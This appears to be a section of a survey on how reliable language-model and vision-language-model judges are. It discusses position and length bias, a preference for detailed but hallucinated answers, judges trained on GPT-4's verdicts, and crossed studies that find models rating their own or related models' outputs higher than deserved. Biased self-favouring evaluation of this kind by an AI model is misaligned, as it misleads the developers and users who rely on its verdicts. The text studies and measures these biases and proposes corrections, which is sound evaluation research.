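Recent studies differ widely on how far one can trust a judge. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users submitted tasks, two web agents (models that operate a browser) carried out each one, and the user chose the better agent or declared a tie. GPT-4o judged 25 of these tasks. It made the same choice as the user 68% of the time when given both a written log of each agent's steps and an animated recording of its screen, 79% with only the log, and 48% with only the recordings.

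*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between its judge and human ratings. The benchmark has 653 questions about images that people had posted on Korean websites. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, compared each answer with a checklist of one to five points and scored each point 1, 0.5 or 0. One point, for example, was whether the answer identifies a device on a steering wheel as a driver monitoring system. Four people rated how appropriate the judge's verdicts were for 250 answers.

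The two results use different measures, so 0.82 doesn't mean that the judge was right 82% of the time. The judges also had very different tasks. Deciding which of two agents did better can be a matter of taste, and a user may reasonably call a close contest a tie. When a new group of people judged the same 25 tasks, their majority choice matched the original user's in only 63.2% of cases, slightly less often than GPT-4o's did. After Anupam and colleagues removed the ties, the group's majority choice matched the user's every time. They conclude that VLMs fall well short of people at this task, but the figures that include ties don't show people doing better.

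A checklist removes much of this ambiguity. Human annotators revised its points, which came from answers that the community found useful. GPT-5-Mini never saw the image and only had to compare one text with another. GPT-4o also did best in *BrowserArena* when it worked from text alone. Both results fit the idea that judges are more reliable when the relevant facts are already in words. The *BrowserArena* result is weak evidence, though, because the difference between 68% and 79% is about three tasks.

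Two features of the Korean study probably also raised its correlation. The raters assessed the judge's verdicts instead of scoring the answers from scratch, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this produces higher agreement. Choi and colleagues drew 50 answers from each fifth of the score range, and a sample with many very good and very bad answers usually gives a higher correlation than one with answers mostly similar in quality.

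The raters still found systematic mistakes. GPT-5-Mini sometimes gave credit for a matching keyword when the answer didn't meet the requirement, or was too lenient with incomplete answers. Choi and colleagues also compared it with three other judges from OpenAI and Google, and their scores correlated at 0.86 or higher. This suggests that random error is low, but the scores could also correlate because the judges share a bias.

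### Swapping answers and controlling length

Altering a judge's input can isolate one possible cause of error at a time. Some changes should not affect the verdict, and others should reverse it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tests the first kind by adding an irrelevant image to text that a VLM is judging and telling the VLM to disregard the image. The added images made the verdicts less stable. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses both kinds. Its judges assess what happened in a simulated grid world, where the researchers can alter the presentation or the events and know what the verdict should be.

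The simplest test is to swap the order of two answers and ask the judge to choose again. If it picks the first answer both times, its choice depends on position rather than quality. In 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* showed that swapping the answers could change which of two models won. Position bias can therefore reverse a published ranking, especially when the models perform similarly.

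To control for position bias, researchers collect a verdict in both orders. They can average each answer's two scores or treat contradictory choices as a tie. If a judge gives an extra point to whichever answer comes first, two answers that both deserve 7 will score 8 and 7 in one order and 7 and 8 in the other, so both average 7.5. This requires twice as many judgments. Position can matter even more with longer lists. Chen and colleagues found that when the instructions for ranking four answers contained the example "ABCD", LLaVA gave that order in 88.2% of its replies.

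To test for length bias, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points, and Gemini's rose by 0.75. This is better evidence of length bias than the fact that long answers tend to get high scores, since long answers are often more helpful.

Neither swapping the order of the answers nor equalising their length controls for every preference a judge may have. A judge that favours detailed answers will pick the same answer in either order, and equalising length removes only the part of that preference that depends on word count.

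### Choosing the more informative answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) directly studied a judge's preference for detail. They call an answer more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as facts, context or explanations. Such an answer may be better or worse, depending on whether the additions are true.

They began by measuring how much the image helps:

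image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

They then had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, from the text alone and without considering whether it was correct. This divides the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the judge's bias:

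informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when the better answer is less informative

The bias is 0 for a judge that does equally well on both groups and 100 for one that always picks the more informative answer. The table shows results on the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*.

| Judge | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Image reliance | Informativeness bias | Bias after equalising length |
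|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 0.99 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 1.98 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 2.82 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | −1.01 | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Including the image raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 1 point, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, which has more questions about hallucination, including the image raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

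In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, and the image is a photograph of a bench there. The first answer correctly says that the name isn't visible. The second gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When the researchers put the question directly to the judge model, it replied that nothing in the picture indicated the name. The model could therefore get the necessary information from the image, but its verdict didn't reflect it.

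To separate this preference from length bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6, so length explains only part of it. But the second figure may overstate the remaining bias, because the repetition could have made the less informative answer unpleasant to read.

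The image clearly influenced some verdicts, since removing it raised informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the judges as "nearly blind" to it. The image helped more on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, which make up only about a third of the benchmark. Image reliance also measures only the net effect on accuracy, so a judge that used the image to correct ten verdicts but spoiled nine others because of it would score close to zero.

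Part of the bias could also come from judges failing to see small details. A judge that can't make out a detail may have no reason to reject the answer that describes it, and would then sensibly choose the more helpful-looking one, even if it doesn't give detail too much weight. The direct questions are meant to rule this out, and Zou and colleagues report that judges "often" answered them correctly. But they give examples rather than a rate, so missed details could still account for some of the 59 points.

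Using GPT-4o to label informativeness seems less of a problem. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its labels matched human labels 91% and 94% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88. Judges from other companies also showed a large bias when measured with the same GPT-4o labels.

The researchers found many errors in the benchmarks' human verdicts and corrected them by hand before testing the judges. One picture showed far more than 27 flags, but annotators had preferred an answer that counted exactly 27 to one that said there were too many to count. Evidently, people can also be misled by precise but false answers. Such corrections add pairs in which the less informative answer is right, so the measured bias depends partly on the researchers' own judgment of the pictures.

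This bias matters for LLaVA's scores because accuracy is the only one of the four criteria in GPT-4's grading prompt that requires knowing what is in the picture. A student model that writes detailed answers could therefore score higher even when some of the details are wrong. GPT-4 had captions and bounding boxes instead of the image, so its bias may have been larger or smaller.

### Writing a corrected answer first

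To give each judge a reference answer, Zou and colleagues had it answer the question itself, then compare the two candidates with its own answer. This led the judge to the right choice in the park-bench example, but it also made judges reject correct details that the reference left out. One judge marked an answer down for giving the position of a sign, although the position was right.

Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge checks both answers against the image, corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support, and merges the results into one text. For example, if a candidate identifies an aeroplane as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which model it is, the merged text calls it a commercial airliner and notes that the model can't be confirmed. The judge then compares the original answers with this text. Because the text covers every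 detail either candidate mentioned, the judge doesn't have to treat an unfamiliar detail as an error.

| GPT-4o as judge | All pairs | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Its own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by between 2.6 and 9.8 points, with the largest gains mostly for the stronger models. It roughly doubled the time per judgment in a test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. That is a good result for a method that requires no training, but GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where the less informative answer was better. Sometimes the correction step missed an error, as when it left "5.2 million" unchanged though the correct figure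 was 5,200 million. In other cases the corrected text was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

In LLaVA's test, GPT-4 also wrote its reference answers without seeing the candidate's answers, so the judge may have marked down correct details in the same way.

### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Another response is to train an open model as a judge, which avoids the cost of a proprietary judge and the risk that its owner will change or withdraw it. For *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 sets of scoring criteria, which GPT-4V expanded to 15,000. GPT-4V then wrote 30,000 instructions with reference answers. For each instruction, it also wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, and explained each score. The team trained LLaVA-1.5 on these 150,000 examples to write the explanation first and then the score.

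Lee and colleagues compared the judges with nine human annotators on 45 questions, 15 from each of three benchmarks. The text-only judge, GPT-4, used captions generated by LLaVA-1.5.

| Correlation with people | LLaVA-Bench | VisIT-Bench | Perception-Bench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.870 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4 | 0.389 | 0.715 | 0.818 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4V | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.934 | 0.771 |

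GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was lowest, at 0.389, on LLaVA-Bench, the benchmark that made this kind of grading popular for VLMs. The test used only 15 questions, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower, and Lee and colleagues used their own detailed criteria instead of LLaVA's. Still, the result gives little support for treating GPT-4's scores on LLaVA-Bench as equivalent to human ratings. Prometheus-Vision did worse on VisIT-Bench, which has more charts and other images with text. The model's training data contained few such images.

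On LLaVA-Bench, Prometheus-Vision's scores had a correlation of 0.786 with GPT-4V's. When the researchers ran GPT-4V again, its new scores had a correlation of 0.769 with its old ones, so the smaller judge reproduced GPT-4V's scores there about as well as GPT-4V itself did. This is impressive if the aim is to replace GPT-4V with a cheaper judge. Prometheus-Vision is less useful as an independent check, because a judge that learns from GPT-4V's scores can also learn its biases.

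LLaVA-Critic also used some human data. Of its roughly 113,000 training examples, about 73,000 have scores from GPT-4o and 25,000 use GPT-4V's ratings to compare answers. The other 15,000, about 13%, use human preferences to compare answers, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons for these too. The table compares the trained judges with LLaVA-OneVision, the VLM they started from. The correlation with GPT-4o is an average over seven benchmarks whose grading instructions also appeared in the training data. The other two columns come from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*.

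| Judge | Scores, correlation with GPT-4o | Scores, correlation with people | Pairs, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% |

Training on GPT-4o's verdicts made the judges agree more closely with people, especially the 7B model. The 72B model gained little on pairwise comparisons, where it was already close to GPT-4o's level. A student judge can in principle overtake its teacher, and on another set of human comparisons LLaVA-Critic-72B was about level with GPT-4o, scoring 73.6% to GPT-4o's 73.4%. But a student trained by imitation has no obvious way to lose a bias present in all of its teacher's verdicts.

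The team also used LLaVA-Critic to train other models. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic compared them in all 20 ordered pairs to guard against position bias. The team then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to make the best answer more probable relative to the worst. Its score on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), which a GPT model grades, rose from 63.4 to 73.5. Its scores on tests with fixed answers barely changed, from 64.3 to 64.1 on MMBench and from 1,511 to 1,500 on MME. The new answers may be more helpful in ways that these tests miss, and they may also be closer to what GPT-4o rates highly, since GPT-4o supplied most of the judgments used to train LLaVA-Critic.

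The scoring formula that Li and colleagues trained avoids this dependence because its altered captions didn't involve another model's judgments. But it can still pick up unwanted cues from its training pairs. When they instead trained it to prefer human captions over a VLM's, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and tended to select captions with more hallucinations. The captions differed in style and length as well as accuracy, and the formula had learned those differences too.

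### How a biased judge can agree with people

GPT-4o's results show how a judge can have a large bias and still agree with people most of the time. Its overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy on the two groups of pairs, weighted by their size. In the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% ≈ 66.4%

GPT-4o was wrong on almost three-quarters of the second group, but that group is small. When Zou and colleagues sampled equal numbers of pairs from the two groups, accuracy fell to around 55%. The formula gives 55.8% for GPT-4o, from the same verdicts and bias.

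A rule that always picks the more informative answer, without using the image, would score 68% on the original benchmark, slightly better than GPT-4o. On the balanced sample, it would score 50%. Agreement with people on typical pairs therefore doesn't show that a judge checks the facts, because the judge may instead rely on a feature that good answers usually have.

The difference matters when a developer compares models unlike those in the benchmark. Suppose one student writes long answers with invented details and another writes short, accurate ones. The better answer would then usually be the less informative one. If GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairs stayed at 26.3%, it would choose the worse student's answer nearly three times out of four. Adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, but the developer could catch the mistake by having people rate a sample of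 these students' answers.

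## Crossed comparisons of judges and the models they grade

LLaVA's test used a single judge, so we can't tell from its scores whether another judge would have rated the models differently. In a crossed comparison, every judge grades the output of every model, and the same models often serve as both judges and test subjects. Researchers can then check whether a judge rates its own output (self-preference) or the output of other models in its family (family preference) higher than the quality justifies.

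### Separating quality from preference

Let P(j, c) be the average score that judge j gives candidate c. It is the sum of four parts:

P(j, c) = overall mean + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction

The judge effect measures how lenient the judge is in general, and the candidate effect measures how well the candidate does across all the judges. The interaction measures how much this judge favors this candidate beyond those two effects. The table shows invented scores out of 10 for two models that grade themselves and each other.

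| | A's answers | B's answers | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Judge B | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Candidate's average | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Judge A looks biased, since it gives its own answers 9 and B's only 6. But judge B also rates A's answers higher, so judge A may simply be right that they are better. On average, the judges put A's answers 2 points ahead. Judge A puts the gap at 3 points and judge B at 1, so each leans towards itself, and the interaction (the last number in each sum) is the same for both:

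Judge A on its own answers: 9 = 8 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5

Judge B on its own answers: 8 = 8 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5

Judge B is therefore as biased as judge A, even though it ranks its own answers second. Comparing the two judges' scores for A's answers would not reveal the bias, because both gave 9. Judge B is more lenient, so a 9 from judge A is a more favorable rating than a 9 from judge B.

The candidate effect reflects the judges' average opinion, which may differ from the candidate's true quality. If every judge overrates detailed answers by the same amount, a model that writes them gets a higher candidate effect and the interactions stay the same. A crossed comparison can therefore reveal only preferences on which the judges differ.

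### Four families of text models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to four families of open-weight text models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers, only those of related models, so the study measures family preference.

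A candidate gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Since each comparison awards one point in total, every judge's average across the four families is 0.5, and the judge effect is zero. There are then two ways to check whether a judge favours its own family. One is to compare its score for that family with its scores for the other three:

difference between candidates = 4/3 × (candidate effect + interaction)

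The alternative is to keep the candidate family fixed and compare its own judge's score with the other judges' scores:

difference between judges = 4/3 × interaction

The factor of 4/3 appears because the effects sum to zero across the four families. If one effect is x, the other three average −x/3, so the difference between it and their average is 4x/3. Only the comparison between judges removes the candidate's quality.

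| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from other judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's average for other families | Difference between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | 0.460 | +0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | 0.486 | +0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | 0.486 | +0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | 0.501 | −0.004 |

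The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, which is 0.076 higher than the 0.421 they received from the other judges. This preference doesn't show in the Yi judge's scores alone, because Yi's answers were the weakest in the group. The Yi judge scored them 0.004 lower than the other families' answers, which it gave an average of 0.501. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the same comparison makes the Qwen judge look far more biased than the Yi judge, although the two favoured their own families by the same amount.

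The average lift across the four families was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. That is enough to affect results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel that represented all four families equally.

The other judges' opinions are an imperfect measure of quality, so Awuni and colleagues also used human verdicts. Two annotators labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family preference, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. This makes quality a less likely explanation, though the verdicts are a rough standard because the annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

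The direction of the lift is more certain than its size, which ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 reasonable ways of analysing the data. Position bias was severe, with swapping the order of the answers reversing the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. The main analysis counts those pairs as ties, which removes any family preference they contain.

### Twelve VLMs grading captions

The most extensive crossed comparison of VLMs is *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 12 VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, giving 54,000 captions. The same 12 models then graded every caption from 0 to 100, once with human captions of the photograph as references and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores. The models include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, three from the LLaVA family and four that use Qwen language models.

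The researchers averaged each judge's scores for each model's captions and standardised the averages in two steps:

1. For each judge, they subtracted its mean score across the 12 models and divided by the standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and in how widely judges spread their scores. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, gave an average of 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Molmo gave 0.490.
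2. For each model's captions, they did the same across the 12 judges. This removes differences in how good the captions are, as far as the judges agree on that.

The result for a judge's own captions is its philautia score, after a Greek word for self-love. A positive score means the judge rated its own captions more favourably than the judges did on average.

All 12 scores were positive, both with and without references. If each judge were as likely to fall below the average as above it, independently of the others, the chance of 12 positive scores would be about 1 in 4,000. The table shows the scores without references. Its last column is for Pomms, the remedy Koyama and colleagues propose, which combines several judges.

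| Model that wrote the captions | Philautia score | Pomms's standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
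| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | −0.26 |

GPT-4o's bias was relatively low. With references, its philautia score was 0.55, and it was the only judge whose score for its own captions was within one standard deviation of its average for all 12 models. Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score with references was slightly lower, at 0.49, but mostly because LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions an exceptionally low score, which increased the spread between judges. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's philautia score would have been 0.93.

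References did not reliably reduce the bias. They raised Molmo's score from 0.86 to 2.62 and Gemini's from 1.84 to 2.64, but lowered DeepSeek's from 2.00 to 1.33.

In one example, Gemini's caption described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. This suggests a source of self-preference that text-only judges don't have. A VLM that misreads a picture when captioning it may misread it the same way when grading, so the false caption looks correct.

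### How large the preference is

A philautia score doesn't measure how large the preference is in rating points. Suppose that after the first step, a model's captions have a score of 0 from eleven judges and 0.1 from the model's own judge. The second step turns the 0.1 into a philautia score of √11, or about 3.32, the highest possible with 12 judges. The philautia score would be the same if the model's own judge had given 2 instead of 0.1.

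InternVL's 3.03 is close to that maximum. The score InternVL gave its own captions stood out from an otherwise fairly consistent group, but the preference could be a fraction of a point or many points. Gemini gave its own captions an average of 0.80 and GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69, but that gap includes any difference in how leniently the two models grade. The study is therefore good evidence that VLMs tend to favour their own captions, but it doesn't show how many places this would move a model in a ranking. It also covers only one-sentence captions, whereas LLaVA's answers often ran to a paragraph.

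### Preferences between related VLMs

Some judges also favoured other models' captions. When judging without references, LLaVA-1.5 gave standardised scores of 1.40 to LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 to LLaVA-OneVision, two of its successors. The four models that use Qwen language models gave one another 9 positive scores out of 12, which Koyama and colleagues found was the second-highest count for any group of four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other strongly.

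Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and training data explain these findings, but this is a conjecture. It is plausible for the LLaVA models, whose history is public. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its instruction data, and LLaVA-OneVision's training data includes captions by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. But the LLaVA models have several things in common, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The explanation is even harder to assess for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's architecture or training data. The two might have learned from similar text, or they might apply similar standards for other reasons. Testing the explanation would require changing a model's training data while keeping the rest the same.

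### Combining several judges

Pomms is a weighted combination of several VLMs' scores. Koyama and colleagues chose the models and weights to match human ratings of captions in Nebula, a dataset with about 26,000 training examples. The version in the table combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2.

For every model, Pomms's score was closer to zero than the philautia score. Some of this comes from averaging, which dilutes the preference if one judge out of five favours its own captions and the others don't. But the bias also fell for models outside the combination, such as Gemini and Molmo, because none of the combined judges was grading its own captions.

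The combination agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. On a scale where 100 means a judge ranks captions exactly as people do, it scored 56.4 on Nebula, compared with GPT-4o's 56.1. On another dataset, Flickr8k-Expert, it scored 59.0, compared with GPT-4o's 61.5. A smaller version with GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 beat GPT-4o on both datasets, with 56.6 and 62.7, and still had less than half of GPT-4o's measured bias. The smaller version seems the better choice for most purposes, since it needs three judgments per caption instead of five.

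### Tests that use human scores

Researchers have run more crossed comparisons of text models, and some include human scores for the same answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models graded the answers too. The researchers then fitted a formula to each judge's scores, which in simplified form is:

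judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference

The self-preference term applies only when a judge grades its own answer, and the family term only when it grades an answer from another model in its family. The paper illustrates this with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

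The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This still matters for close rankings, because most scores were between 0.9 and 1, and the gap between these two models was also about 0.02. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

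The method relies on the human scores to capture quality. If they miss some of what makes GPT-4o's answers better, the formula counts the higher scores GPT-4o correctly gives those answers as bias. It would also mistake a preference for length for self-bias if a judge scored long answers higher than people do and wrote long answers itself. The results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for length, and when they used scores from unrelated models instead of people.

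Other comparisons with human scores give conflicting results on whether judges favor related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, subtracted the preference that unrelated judges showed and still found a positive preference for most pairs of related judges and writers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a similar correction for three model families and found no effect, with estimates between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations.

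### Eight current models answering medical questions

Self-preference has persisted as models have improved. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy, and ranked them, without being told which model wrote each one.

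The main measure compares judges on the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

With ranks, a lenient judge can't move every answer up, so the judge effect is again zero. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed them. All eight favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts. The table compares this measure with two others for five of the judges.

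| Judge | Rank bias | Own score minus other judges' score | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Whether GPT-5.6 Terra seems to favor its own answers depends on the measure. It gave them lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them above nearly all the competition, so it must have graded the other models even more strictly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers ahead of 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them about second on average. Its answers could therefore gain only about one position, and its rank bias of 0.97 is close to that limit, so the figure may understate its preference.

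Adding the names of the models to their answers reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. The preference therefore doesn't depend on a label, and hiding authorship does little to prevent it. It may come from the style of the answers or from the judge agreeing with their content.

Ansari and colleagues also report a family preference of 1.27 positions, but that average includes judges ranking their own answers, which makes it weaker evidence. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, provides a cleaner but much smaller comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Neither study rules out that the related judge was right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so it is unknown which medical judge was closest to expert opinion.

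### A shared taste for model-written text

A reanalysis of data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025 gave a very different result. They had shown five text models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The models usually chose the item with the model-written description, a preference that Laurito and colleagues called "AI–AI bias".

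The same five models had written the descriptions, so the data form a crossed comparison. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used it to test whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. After accounting for how attractive each writer's text was overall and how often each judge chose model-written text, the models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

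To check whether this difference could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. 17 of these produced a difference at least as large as the real one, so the result is not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, also showed no sign of family preference, though one pair is too little evidence to conclude much.

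The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. In the decomposition, the models' shared preference appears as a high candidate effect, which could easily be mistaken for high quality without human choices to compare it with.

Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a commercial interest in the question. However, the analysis uses public data, and the recomputed figures match the published ones.

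### Predictable text

Judges may favour related models because their text is easier to predict. A language model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a judge built on the same model or trained on similar data would probably do the same. If judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, this would produce self-preference and family preference even if the judge can't identify which model wrote the text.

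Awuni and colleagues tested part of this by recording the probability that each judge assigned to the words of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token had a probability of about 50% in a related model's answer and 25% in an unrelated one's. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale.

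A judge might find an answer predictable because it agrees with the reasoning, and rate it highly for the same reason, so the 61% figure doesn't establish that predictability causes that share of the preference. To find the cause, researchers would need to vary an answer's predictability without changing its quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which Żatuchin cites, reports a related experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so style seems to account for a good part of it, but not all.

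### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A strong model should prefer its own answers when they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how often this explains self-preference. They had eleven text models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the researchers could check which answers were right.

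The researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, so its preference for its own answers was almost entirely justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

The two percentages are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100 such cases and always chooses its own answer in those. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, or about three, then 96 of those 99 choices, or 97%, are correct. Such a judge would be reliable for comparing itself with weaker models, but poor at noticing when a competitor found something it missed.

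Even the 86% may not be favouritism. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve, it is probably also too hard for it to grade. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

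The control compares how often a judge prefers its own worse answer to a better one with how often it prefers another model's worse answer to that same better one. A judge that is merely confused should make both mistakes about equally often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma 2 9B, however, still favored its own answers by 22.9 points on a set of open-ended questions.

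This is a strong objection to studies that only count how often a judge chooses its own mistakes. It is a weaker objection to crossed comparisons, where general confusion would affect a judge's scores for all candidates. But it suggests a better test for VLMs. When Gemini gave full marks to its own caption about beehives, it may have favoured its own writing or misread the picture again. Giving it another model's caption with the same mistake would help to show which.

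### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics the studies use. Studies that report how often a judge prefers itself mix preference with quality, as the comparison between candidates did for Yi and Qwen. The remaining measures use different units. Moving up 1.22 places in a list of eight means beating 1.22 more of the seven competitors, a gain of about 17 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, which is much more than the 6.7 points found by Awuni and colleagues. The 0.02 found by Spiliopoulou and colleagues is on a rating scale and isn't directly comparable with either, and the philautia scores can't be converted.

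The tasks differ as well. The models in Żatuchin's data chose between a model's text and a person's text about the same item. Both texts were based on the same facts, so they could differ mainly in style, and the models largely chose the same style. A medical answer also contains decisions about what to recommend and what evidence to cite. Self-preference has more ways to appear there, because a judge can favour its own answer when those decisions match its own judgments.

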